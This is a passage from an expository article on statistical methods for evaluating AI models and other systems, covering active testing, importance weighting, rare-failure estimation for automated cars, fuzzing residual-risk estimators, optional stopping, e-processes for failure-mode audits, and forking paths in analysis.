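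If an evaluator could draw only from the inputs on which the target fails, each with equal probability, one test would be enough to determine the number of failures, which is one divided by that probability. In practice, the surrogate's predictions of these inputs are imperfect, and poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Kossen and colleagues also give every input a minimum probability of selection, so that a badly wrong surrogate can't produce very large weights.

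For the same precision, testing image classifiers this way took about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of image. Without the weights, this method clearly overstated the target's error.

The results depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. Using the target's own uncertainty takes the least compute, but for one classifier this did worse than random sampling. When a target is confident in a wrong answer, its uncertainty is low, so the evaluator tends to skip the inputs that contribute most to its error. A surrogate of a different type did best in that experiment, even though it was simple and took little compute, apparently because it made different mistakes from the target.

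Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation the method needs enough to use it on language models. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never retrained it. The surrogate can also be much smaller than the target; they used a model with 7 billion parameters to guide the testing of one with 70 billion. Across four text-classification tasks, the median reduction in squared error compared with random sampling was 32%, which a random sample would need about 47% more tests to match. The reduction was typically between 25% and 50%, and sometimes reached 80%.

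The method failed in one case because of wrong labels, which weighting does not correct. The larger surrogate did badly at evaluating a 70-billion-parameter target on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 sentences on which the target's answer differed most strongly from the label and found that 75% were mislabelled. Active testing worked again after they removed 136 suspicious sentences.

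Active testing also makes it harder to tell how accurate an estimate is, because the results are not independent and an evaluator normally makes only one run. Berrada and colleagues estimate this accuracy by repeatedly resampling that run's weighted results, though they concede that the method has no theoretical guarantee. Their intervals should have contained the true error 95% of the time, but they report an actual figure of 88% in one place and, in another, about 94% for most runs with at least 100 labels.

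### Large weights and written answers

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted active testing to models that write out their answers instead of choosing a label, and its advantage disappeared. They measured the surrogate's uncertainty in two ways, one based on the words of its answers and the other on their meaning. With 100 tests on each of four benchmarks, neither beat random sampling.

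Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the weights. When the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the target, the evaluator is unlikely to select it. If the evaluator does select it and the target fails, that failure receives a large weight and can dominate the estimate. This happened often because the surrogate and the target regularly differed in which questions were hard for them.

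Their alternative sorts the questions into five groups by how much the surrogate's ten answers to each question differ in meaning. The evaluator tests groups with more disagreement somewhat more heavily and picks questions at random within each group. Apart from rounding, no question is more than five-thirds as likely to be picked as any other, so no failure can count for much more than the rest in the estimate. Squared error fell by up to 28% with 70 tests, and the method needed 22.9% fewer tests on average for the same precision.

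This is less than the saving from active testing on images. The method is also not adaptive in the sense used here, because the evaluator sets the groups and the number of tests in each before the target answers anything. Berrada and colleagues tried a non-adaptive variant of active testing, which chose questions using only the surrogate's uncertainty, and found that it still worked well. Part of the gain from active testing therefore comes from testing some questions more heavily than others, which doesn't require feedback from the target.

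Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, keep the weights but make them less troublesome. They use a cheap model to guess the right answer for every input in the pool, which gives a predicted error for each one. The evaluator then estimates the average of

actual error − λ × (predicted error − average predicted error over the pool)

The part in brackets averages zero over the whole pool, so subtracting it introduces no bias for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are bad. If they are good, it removes much of the variation between inputs, so drawing an unusual set of tests affects the estimate less. A badly chosen λ makes the estimate worse, but the best λ multiplies its variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance roughly in half, but one of 0.3 cuts it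 by only 9%.

In experiments on image classification and on predicting numbers from tables, the method outperformed earlier ones and reached accurate confidence intervals with fewer labels. These experiments don't show whether the method would solve the problem that Liu and colleagues found with written answers. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove that the method's confidence intervals are valid only as the number of tests grows large.

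### Searching for crashes and counting them

All of these studies estimate the rates of fairly common errors. A failure that happens once in several million attempts is much harder to measure, and a successful search can enormously reduce the testing needed. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with automated cars. Average US drivers have about 1.9 crashes per million miles, so an automated car would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles in ordinary traffic to show that it was as safe.

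Feng and colleagues trained a program to control the simulated cars around the automated car being tested. Most of the time, these cars behave as real drivers do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the program makes one of them do something risky, such as cutting in, with a probability that depends on where all the cars are. The test is adaptive because the traffic responds to how the automated car has driven so far.

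The weight of each drive is the probability of the other cars' manoeuvres in natural traffic, divided by their probability in the test. The program records both probabilities at each step, then multiplies the ratios from all the steps together. If it makes a car 100 times as likely to cut in as a real driver would be in the same position, and all other probabilities match natural traffic, a resulting crash counts as a hundredth of a crash.

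On a simulated two-lane motorway, the car crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre drives in the dangerous traffic and 0.000016% in natural traffic, so the raw rate from the dangerous traffic was about 20,000 times too high. After weighting, the two rates agreed to within the precision of the tests, both overall and for different types of crash. Estimating the rate to within about 30% took 91,000 drives on average in the dangerous traffic and 190 million in natural traffic.

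Training the traffic to cause as many crashes as possible could make the estimate wrong. In one version, the program learned from data produced by its own changing behaviour. The crash rate rose substantially during training, as it should in a search for crashes, but the estimated crash rate in natural traffic was too low, even with weights. The version that learned from data produced by a fixed rule gave the right answer. The search probably concentrates on some failures and hardly ever samples others, as when 95 of 100 tests fell in a single category. Most runs then miss what the rarely sampled failures add to the crash rate.

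Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while feeding its computer simulated traffic as though it were real. They reached the same precision with 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, where ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million. Nobody could run 20 million track drives to check this, so the direct evidence that the weights work comes from the simulations. The crash estimates also depend on a model of natural traffic that includes other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather or other operating conditions.

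People who evaluate language models seldom have anything like those traffic records. A developer that keeps logs of real requests could sample from them with known probabilities and calculate weights in the same way. But for an invented scenario, such as the wealth-management firm in Petri's example, nobody knows how often similar situations arise in real use. Failures in such scenarios show that the target can misbehave, but multiplying them by a guessed weight would not give a reliable estimate of how often it does.

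### When random tests find no failures

A search that finds no failures gives an estimated failure rate of zero, which is rarely believable. How much a pass should change anyone's mind depends on the search's power to find failures, but tests drawn at random from real use also give a simple upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *r*, then *n* such tests will all pass with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper confidence limit when all *n* tests pass.

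The *rule of three* states that if *n* random tests produce no failures, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. That limit is about 1% after 300 tests and about one in 10,000 after 30,000 tests. The rule covers only failures that the judge can recognize.

Tests that concentrate on a suspected weakness give a looser upper limit on the overall failure rate. If the evaluator draws half of 100 tests from a category that makes up 5% of use, and the system passes all 100, the limit is about 5.5% instead of 3%, because only 50 tests covered the other 95% of use.

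When an evaluator improvises, 3/*n* isn't an upper limit on the failure rate in use. The rule gives 0.6% for any 500 tests without a failure, however the evaluator chose them. But 500 variations on one question provide little evidence about any other question, while 500 tests that explore the target's most likely weaknesses may provide much better evidence than 500 random tests.

### Estimating what the search has yet to find

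Software testers face the same problem with *fuzzing*, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs for another program and checks for crashes and other errors. A fuzzer can run for a week and find nothing. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company told him the decision was based mostly on experience.

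Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method from ecologists, who need to estimate how many species they have missed in a forest. He treats each kind of program behaviour as a species, for example each path that an input can take through the code. The *Good–Turing* estimate of the chance that the next test will show a new behaviour is

*f*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of tests so far and *f*₁ is the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once. If 10,000 tests have produced 20 behaviours that appeared only once, the estimated chance is 0.2%.

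The formula relies on the order of random tests being arbitrary, so any of the 10,000 could equally well have come last. A test in last place would have shown something new only if no other test showed the same behaviour, which is true of 20 of them. If an error counts as a behaviour of its own and none has appeared yet, the next test should be no more likely to reveal an error than to reveal something new. Böhme therefore uses the estimate as an upper bound on the remaining risk.

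For random tests, this bound is often looser than the rule of three, which gives 0.03% here. It is also an estimate without a margin of error. If every observed behaviour has appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, although the tests may still have missed a rare behaviour. Its advantage is that it uses information from the tests that passed. If new behaviours keep appearing, the tester knows that much of the program remains unexplored, even if no errors have been found.

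### How feedback breaks the estimates

Modern fuzzers base new tests on earlier results instead of drawing them at random. When an input reaches a new part of the program, the fuzzer keeps it and makes small changes to it to generate further inputs. The chance of reaching any particular part of the program therefore changes as the search goes on. The argument for the Good–Turing estimate no longer holds, because it assumes that the order of the tests is arbitrary, and the last test now depends on what the earlier ones found. Researchers call the resulting error in the estimate *adaptive bias*.

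For example, suppose an input triggers an error only if it passes two checks. A random input passes the first check once in 10,000 tries, and an input that passes the first will pass the second once in 100 tries, so random tests would reveal the error once in a million tries. A fuzzer runs 10,000 tests without an error, but the last input passes the first check. The fuzzer then bases all its new inputs on that one, and they all pass the first check too. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% for the chance of an error on the next test, but the actual chance is now 1%.

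The chance that a random input reveals the error is still one in a million. The tests that found no error poorly predicted what the fuzzer would find next, because the fuzzer had changed. Even an accurate estimate of what a fuzzer will find next is not an estimate of how often the system fails in use, because ordinary users don't send the inputs that a fuzzer generates.

Estimates can also be too high. If a search has exhausted one part of a program and moved on to another where there is little to find, behaviours that occurred only once in the first part still count towards *f*₁, so the formula predicts more discoveries than the search is likely to make.

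Böhme tested the estimators on AFL, a widely used fuzzer that relies on feedback, in campaigns on six programs totalling 8.2 months of fuzzing. Despite the adaptive bias, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the campaigns grew longer. He called the study preliminary. In 2021, however, he and two colleagues reported in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for random testing substantially understated the remaining risk when the fuzzer used feedback, so a tester who trusted them could stop far too early. The paper proposed new estimators that allow for the changing chance of discovery.

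*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a correction that assumes the chances change little over a short stretch of the search. The method shuffles the tests within such a stretch, which makes their order arbitrary again, and then estimates how fast random testing with the same average chances would reach new parts of the program. It repeats this for many overlapping stretches and plots the estimates against the length of the search on logarithmic scales. The estimates form roughly a straight line, which the method extends to predict later rates.

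On four of five programs, the predictions had at most a tenth of the error of an existing method that ignores adaptive bias. They were especially accurate at long range, up to three times the length of the search so far. But Liyanage and colleagues observed the straight line and have no proof that it will continue. The method predicts how quickly the fuzzer will reach new code, so a developer who wants to know about errors has to assume that the two are closely linked. In the example with two checks, nothing before the fuzzer passes the first check would suggest what lies behind it.

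Deciding what counts as a species is harder still for AI systems. A fuzzer can record exactly which lines of code an input has reached, but a language model's answers have no such natural units. An evaluator could group answers by meaning, as ProbeLLM does with failures. Finer groups would produce more behaviours that appear only once, and therefore a higher estimate of the remaining risk, so two evaluators who grouped the same transcripts differently could get different estimates.

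A simpler solution is to keep some tests out of the search. An evaluator with 1,000 tests could draw 300 at random from real requests and use the other 700 to investigate suspected weaknesses. If none of the 300 fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate in use. The evaluator must fix the number of random tests in advance and keep their results separate, even if the search finds something alarming. Adding failures from the search to the random sample would bring back the bias that random sampling avoids.

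## Deciding when to stop testing

The rule of three assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of tests in advance. But an evaluator who planned 300 tests may stop after 120 because the answer already looks clear, or add another 100 because it doesn't. Deciding when to stop testing based on the results so far is called *optional stopping*. It can save many tests, but with ordinary statistical methods it also raises the chance of a false alarm.

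Suppose two models are equally good, and an evaluator compares them with a 5% significance test, which wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time. If the evaluator repeats the test after every 100 questions and stops as soon as it shows a difference, each look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how fast this error grows, and one of their questions was whether it becomes noticeable only after a very large number of looks. It becomes noticeable almost at once. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives these figures for equally spaced looks:

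| Number of looks, each with a 5% test | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

(*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, gives 19% for five looks, but in this table that is the figure for ten.)

If every look used entirely new data, five looks would produce a false alarm 23% of the time and ten looks 40%. The actual figures are lower because successive looks share most of their data. But the chance of a false alarm keeps growing with more looks, and an evaluator who is willing to test indefinitely is certain to find a "significant" difference between two identical models. This is because once the sample is 100 times as large as it was at an earlier look, the old results make up only 1% of it, so the evaluator has almost a fresh 5%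 chance of a false alarm.

Stopping at the first significant result also exaggerates real differences, because the evaluator tends to stop when chance has pushed the measured difference up.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets the evaluator decide after each result whether to stop testing. It compares two hypotheses, for example that a target succeeds on 90% of tests or on 70%. After each test the evaluator calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the results so far if the rate is 70%, divided by their probability if it is 90%. The evaluator stops and concludes that the rate is 70% if the ratio rises to (1 − β)/α, or that it is 90% if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). Here α is the accepted chance of wrongly concluding 70%, and β is the accepted chance of wrongly concluding 90%.

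With α at 5% and β at 10%, the limits are 18 and about 0.105. The test ends in favour of the higher failure rate if the first three attempts all fail, and in favour of the lower one if the first nine all succeed. It takes about 18 attempts on average, whichever of the two rates is correct. A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 33 for the same error rates.

The saving is smaller if the true rate lies between the two, at 82% for instance, because the ratio then drifts slowly and the test can run for a long time. This form of the method also assumes a single success rate throughout, so it doesn't suit an evaluator who switches between kinds of task to find one the system does badly.

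### Looks planned in advance

Clinical trials usually have a committee that examines the data a few times, not after every patient, so statisticians developed *group sequential* methods. These allow a planned number of looks at the data and apply a stricter significance threshold at each look than a single test would need. The simplest version, which Stuart Pocock described in 1977, uses the same threshold every time. The statistician Klim McPherson had calculated that, with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% per look keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

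A second version, by O'Brien and Fleming, is very strict early on and relaxes towards the end. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* describes a trial of when to start kidney patients on dialysis and similar treatments. The trial planned looks after 90, 180 and 270 deaths, with thresholds of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. The two extra looks gave the investigators two chances to stop early and raised the number of patients needed from 546 to 560, an increase of less than 3%.

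McPherson stressed that a trial's protocol should specify the number and timing of looks at the data. This is easy in a trial, but an AI evaluator exploring an unfamiliar model may not know in advance how many looks will be useful, and may want to stop because an expert is no longer available.

### Betting against a claim

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis that stays valid whenever one chooses to stop testing. It is easiest to understand as a bet. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and, on each test, bets that the hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is true, the odds are fair and the sceptic can't expect a profit. A large profit is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

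Take the claim that a target succeeds at least 90% of the time, and a sceptic who bets that it succeeds only 70% of the time. Each result multiplies the sceptic's money by its probability at 70%, divided by its probability at 90%. A failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a success by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. One possible run goes as follows:

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
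| Result | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Evidence | 0.78 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 23 |

After four failures in nine tests, the evidence has passed 20, so the evaluator can reject the claim. The limit is 20 because the accepted chance of a false alarm is 5%, and 1/0.05 = 20.

The limit follows from Ville's inequality. If the target succeeds exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which is 1 after rounding. If it succeeds more often, the average is below 1. So the sceptic's average wealth never exceeds the initial one unit, whatever the stopping rule. Suppose the sceptic always quits on reaching 20 units. If the sceptic reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those wins alone would bring the average above 1, since wealth can't go below zero to offset them. So the sceptic reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, however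 long the game lasts.

The same argument covers an evaluator who picks every category after studying the earlier results. If the target does succeed at least 90% of the time in *every* category, as claimed, then the next test has at most a 10% chance of failing, whichever category it comes from and whatever the earlier results were. The average multiplier for that test is therefore still at most 1. Unlike importance weighting, this method doesn't require the evaluator to know or report the rule behind the choices.

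The guarantee requires the evaluator to draw each test at random within the chosen category, count every result, and fix each bet before seeing the answer. The draw must be random because even a sound category contains some inputs that fail, and the evaluator could otherwise favour those. An evaluator who chose the best-fitting bet after seeing the first answer would multiply the evidence by 10 after a failure and by 1.11 after a success. Even with a target that succeeds 90% of the time, the multiplier would average 2, so the evidence would double on average without justification.

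Being free to stop at any time makes the test less sensitive. Four failures in ten tests would give evidence of 17.9, just short of the limit. An ordinary test planned for exactly ten attempts would count the same result as clearly significant, because a target with a 90% success rate fails that often only 1.3% of the time. A poor choice of bet weakens the test even more, though it doesn't create false alarms. With the bet at 70%, the evidence tends to shrink for any category with a success rate above about 81%, so the test will usually miss a category where the target succeeds 85% of the time.

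### Two claims in one audit

Zhou and colleagues use e-processes to test their two opposing hypotheses, the model's and the auditor's. The sceptic's bet above is the simplest test of the model's hypothesis that no failure mode exists.

They also tried three refinements. The first updates the bet from past results, so an auditor who finds a group failing half the time starts betting on about that rate. The second allows for a slow start. If the auditor runs 20 tests in sound categories and the target passes them all, the bet at 70% leaves the evidence at 0.0066, and it has to recover from that low level once the auditor finds the weak category. The second refinement therefore splits the first unit of money among many possible starting times. With 40 equal shares, the share that enters at test 21 still has its full 0.025, almost four times as much. The third refinement combines the first two.

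The auditor's hypothesis is that, from some point within a budget of *m* tests onward, every group the auditor tests will score below the threshold *q*. The model passes if this hypothesis is rejected.

Nobody can usefully test the auditor's hypothesis before the budget is spent. In the proof, two auditors each have a budget of 40 tests and choose the first 39 in the same way. From test 40 onwards, the first keeps testing sound groups, while the second tests only a weak group. The second auditor's hypothesis is true, so a valid procedure may reject it at most 5% of the time. But the two audits are indistinguishable up to test 39, so by then the procedure can't reject the first auditor's hypothesis more than 5% of the time either. It would do no better than ignoring the results and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

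Once the budget is spent, a second e-process starts with the bet reversed. Suppose *q* is 90% and the bet is that the target succeeds 97% of the time in the groups the auditor is now testing. A success multiplies the evidence by 0.97/0.9 = 1.078 and a failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. The target then needs 40 successes in a row for the evidence to reach 20, and each failure means it needs about 16 more successes. A pass therefore takes roughly 80 tests in all, while three early failures in a row are enough to reject the model's hypothesis.

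The two hypotheses can't both be true, because the auditor can't settle on weak groups if none exist. At most one of them can be wrongly rejected, so the overall chance of a false report stays at 5% without further correction. Both hypotheses are false if a failure mode exists but the auditor doesn't find it. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues recommend combining an expert's hunches, which help when data are scarce, with an automated search that would eventually find any failure mode.

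They suggest a larger *m* when the risks are high or when a failure mode could be small. Another option is to set *m* to the number of attempts a typical user would make when trying out the system. A pass then gives some evidence of what such a user is likely to run into.

The guarantee changes when the auditor writes the tests instead of drawing them from real inputs. These tests reflect the auditor's idea of what users ask, so a failure mode found this way may make up less than the required minimum share of actual use. If the system passes, the guarantee covers only the mix of questions that the auditor tends to write.

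### The simulated flaw and the clinical notes

The experiment with a planted chemistry weakness used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. The threshold *q* was 85%, the budget *m* was 40 and an audit could use at most 250 questions. Zhou and colleagues simulated the right and wrong answers, setting the success rate in chemistry at 25–40% for the severe version of the flaw, 50–75% for the medium version and 60–77% for the mild one. The sound version's rate was 92–96%. The auditor saw only the text of each question and the result, not the question's subject.

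The procedure with both refinements detected the flaw most often. Updating the bet generally helped, while allowing for a slow start helped mainly when the bet could also change. The ranking was much the same with a budget of 10 or 70, and when the auditor used questions written by a language model. A further experiment, which also tested the combined procedure, used bird photographs with a simulated weakness on black species and found similar trends.

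None of the procedures reported a failure mode in the sound model. This is reassuring, but a false alarm was less likely than in the worst case because the model's chemistry results were well above the threshold. The proof is a stronger reason to trust the error rate. The planted flaw was also large. Chemistry accounts for 42% of the questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the procedures can find a failure mode near the 5% minimum.

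The audit of clinical notes used real errors. Human annotators checked each of 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with them 88% of the time on average, above the threshold of 83%, but 11 of the 28 categories fell below it. Agreement was lowest for identifying high-priority patients, at 58%, and patients' contacts, at 68%.

Each audit began with 20 random comparisons and could use up to 400. Over 40 repetitions, the combined procedure again had more power and needed fewer checks than every other method except an auditor that knew in advance which categories were weak. There were 11 weak categories, though, so even a mediocre search had a good chance of finding one. The error guarantee also covers choices made by a human, but Zhou and colleagues tested only automated auditors, so the practical benefit for a human tester is still unknown.

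### Stopping rules for benchmarks

Evaluators who run ordinary benchmarks usually want a score or a ranking, not a failure mode, but they also waste tests by continuing after the answer is clear. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's planned looks to 206 models that answer questions about images. Their system examines the results after each batch and offers six reasons to stop:

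- one model is significantly better than another
- the two are equivalent for practical purposes
- the score is precise enough
- the score is clearly above or below a required level
- a worthwhile difference has become unlikely
- more questions would add little precision

Measuring a model's score to within 3 points either way took about 15% of the questions, 2.5 points took 20%, and 1.5 points took about half. Going from 8,000 questions to all 14,400 narrowed the interval's full width only from 2.9 points to 2.7. The overall score is the plain average of several datasets, so the smallest and noisiest of them limit its precision.

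The researchers also compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50. The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs with 95% confidence, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55%. The sequential method did better because it could use more questions on close pairs, up to the whole benchmark, and fewer on the others. The result doesn't mean that it extracts more information from each question, and Arviv and colleagues note that the method they used for the fixed sample is statistically more powerful at the same size. Sequential testing usually saved at least 60% of the questions when two models differed by more than 2 points, but typically needed all of them when the difference was less than 1.2 points. The 95% confidence applies to each pair separately, since the study didn't correct for comparing many pairs.

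*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a Bayesian program by Pilditch, who works at the UK AI Security Institute. The program stops a test when the range of plausible scores is narrow enough, which by default means that an interval with a 97% probability of containing the score is less than 5 percentage points wide. It also ends the test if the interval has stopped shrinking.

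He tried the program in nine settings, each with about 200 questions asked ten times. It would have removed between 57% and 97% of the roughly 2,000 attempts in each setting, depending on the type of score and how well the model did. The shortened results differed from the full ones by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. The size of the reduction depends on how many attempts were originally planned, and ten per question is a lot if the aim is only to estimate an average. The comparison shows that the shortened runs agree with the full runs, but it doesn't show that the stated intervals are accurate. In a separate simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

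Stopping when an estimate is precise is usually safer than stopping when it is favourable, because precision depends mainly on the amount of data. The exception is when the success rate is near zero. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time has a 74% chance of failing its first 30 attempts, which would make its success rate look both very low and fairly precisely measured. Optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%, so that testing continues for longer. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time, but Pilditch tested it separately.

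### The link to two-stage trials

Medical statisticians have long used two-stage adaptive designs, in which investigators examine the first-stage results and may then change the size of the second stage, or choose which treatment or group of patients to study. In *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, Brannath and Fischer (2026) prove that these designs are formally equivalent to tests based on e-values. An *e-value* is a single number that measures the evidence against a hypothesis and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, like one multiplier in the sceptic's bet.

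In advance, the investigators choose a rule that turns the first-stage results into *A*, the chance of a false alarm allowed in the second stage. More promising results give a larger *A*, but the average of *A* must be at most 5% when the treatment has no effect. Brannath and Fischer treat *A*/0.05 as the first e-value. The second e-value is 1/*A* if the final test is significant and zero if it isn't.

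Suppose the first stage gives an *A* of 20%. The first e-value is 0.20/0.05 = 4. The investigators can redesign the second stage as they like, as long as its false-alarm rate is at most 20%. If that stage gives a significant result, the second e-value is 1/0.20 = 5 and the product is 20, the limit in the betting example. Otherwise, the product is zero. The same construction works for any number of stages, and the proof also works in reverse, from e-values to adaptive designs.

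No method can both use up the whole error allowance and keep the option of continuing. A trial is usually designed to use the whole 5%, which makes it as powerful as possible, so it ends with a final yes or no. An e-process typically ends somewhere between the two. An evaluator who stops with evidence of 8 hasn't rejected the claim, but a colleague can run more tests next month and multiply the new evidence into the old. A trial that ended with a product of zero can't be extended this way, because zero multiplied by any new evidence is still zero.

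That option is useful when the person running the tests has a stake in the result. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a drug developer who decides after each trial how large the next one should be, or whether to quit. The regulator multiplies the e-values from all the trials and approves the drug if their product reaches a threshold fixed in advance. Even if the developer plans each step to maximize its profit, an ineffective drug has no more than the stated chance of approval. The same protection would apply to an AI developer testing its own model, provided that whoever combines the e-values receives the results of every test.

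### Does the reason for stopping matter?

All these corrections assume that the evaluator's plans for stopping affect what the results mean. Some statisticians deny this. Suppose two evaluators want to rule out a failure rate of 10% or more. Each runs 50 tests and sees 2 failures, the second of them on the last test. One had planned to run 50 tests, and the other had planned to stop at the second failure. For the first evaluator, the probability of so few failures at a 10% rate is 11%, which isn't significant. For the second, the probability of waiting at least 50 tests for two failures is 3.7%, which is significant. Their conclusions differ only because their plans did, even though the target behaved the same way in both cases.

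According to the *likelihood principle*, the evidence in a result depends only on how probable that result is under each hypothesis, up to a constant factor. If the failure rate is *r*, both evaluators' results have a probability proportional to *r*²(1 − *r*)⁴⁸, so they provide the same evidence. Bayesian statistics follows this principle because Bayes' rule uses the data only through those probabilities. The likelihood principle implies the *stopping rule principle*, which Pilditch gives as a main reason for making optstop Bayesian.

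Frequentists judge a method by how often it would mislead people who used it repeatedly, and by that standard the stopping plan matters. An evaluator who keeps testing until a 5% test is significant will always report a difference, whether or not one exists, so the report is worthless. Peter Armitage took this view of clinical trials. Anscombe's *Sequential Medical Trials* (1963) describes him as treating control of both false alarms and misses as a primary requirement. Mayo's account of severity leads to the same conclusion, because a claim that the evaluator was bound to reach has not passed a severe test.

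Part of the disagreement disappears when both sides state their hypotheses in advance. The sceptic's evidence against the 90% claim is also a Bayes factor, the Bayesian measure of how far the data favour one hypothesis over another. Suppose half of all targets succeed 70% of the time and the other half 90%. Of the audits that end with a Bayes factor of 23 in favour of the lower rate, 23/24, or 96%, will concern a target with that rate, whatever made the evaluators stop. A frequentist can also accept the 23 as evidence, because of Ville's inequality.

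The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder argued in 2014 that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians and recommended it in practice. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) varied and extended his experiment in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. They found that his conclusion can fail when researchers use default priors, which are chosen for convenience rather than belief. Most practical uses of Bayes factors involve such priors. They distinguish four types of default prior, for which the problem ranges from none to quite severe.

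This can happen in the example if the flawed targets really succeed 85% of the time, but the evaluator still bets on 70% because that is the program's default. An audit with 4 failures in 9 tests still gives evidence of 23, but now only 79% of such audits concern a flawed target. An audit with 9 failures in 36 tests gives almost the same evidence, 22, and 89% of those concern a flawed target. How often a given level of evidence is misleading therefore depends on how long the audits run, which depends on the stopping rule.

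Pilditch acknowledges a related difficulty in his own program, optstop. For individual questions, it uses a prior that depends on the answers already seen, which the stopping rule principle doesn't strictly cover. He argues that this does little harm because the prior's influence fades as answers accumulate, and because optstop uses a fixed prior when deciding whether to end a whole task. That seems reasonable, but it justifies the method only approximately, whereas an e-process has an exact guarantee.

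The dispute also bears on the target that refused 499 times and complied on attempt 500. By the likelihood principle, it doesn't matter whether the evaluator planned 500 attempts or planned to stop at the first failure. A frequentist will object to the estimate of one in 500, because if every evaluator stops at the first failure and reports one divided by the number of attempts, the reports for a target that fails 0.2% of the time will average 1.2%, six times too high. Evaluators who stop after a set number of failures, two or more, can avoid this bias by leaving out the last test, which had to be a failure. For example, an evaluator who stops at five failures and sees the fifth on test 1,001 would report 4 failures in 1,000.

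## Telling real patterns from accidents of the search

After a search, an evaluator has a list of failures and wants to say what they have in common. A developer can do more with "the target misreads dates" than with three wrong answers about dates. But the general statement can be false even if all three answers were wrong.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure mode, which is a predictive relationship between inputs and outputs, from a set of failure cases, which predicts nothing however striking the examples are. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model looked for weaknesses in an image generator that had to complete the missing half of symmetrical pictures. The model reported that the generator's success rate fell below 90% on Chinese characters, but the generator got 95 of 100 new attempts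 right.

Accidental patterns are easy to find because every input has many features. Suppose a target fails at random on 3 prompts out of 40. The evaluator can describe a prompt by 30 independent features, such as whether it mentions a date or contains a negation. Each feature is present in one prompt in five. The chance that all three failures share a given feature is 0.2³, or 0.8%, but the chance that they share at least one of the 30 is 21%. With 100 features it is 55%, and a language model reading transcripts can easily think of 100.

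### Forking paths

Testing one idea instead of 100 features does not protect an evaluator from false findings if the data influenced the choice of idea. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish a researcher who runs many analyses and reports the best from one who runs a single analysis but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently. They think the second case also makes false findings more likely, and is far more common.

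In their example, a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the questions are about health care or the military. An effect that appears only among men would fit the theory, because men may be more ideological, but so would an effect that appears only among women, because women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher looks at the data, runs the one test that now seems sensible, and honestly reports having run only one.

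The chance of a false alarm depends on all the tests the evaluator would have been willing to run. If an evaluator would have reported a difference in any one of four separate groups of prompts, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of a false report is 19%. The chance is still 19% if the evaluator glances at the results first and formally tests only the group that stands out.

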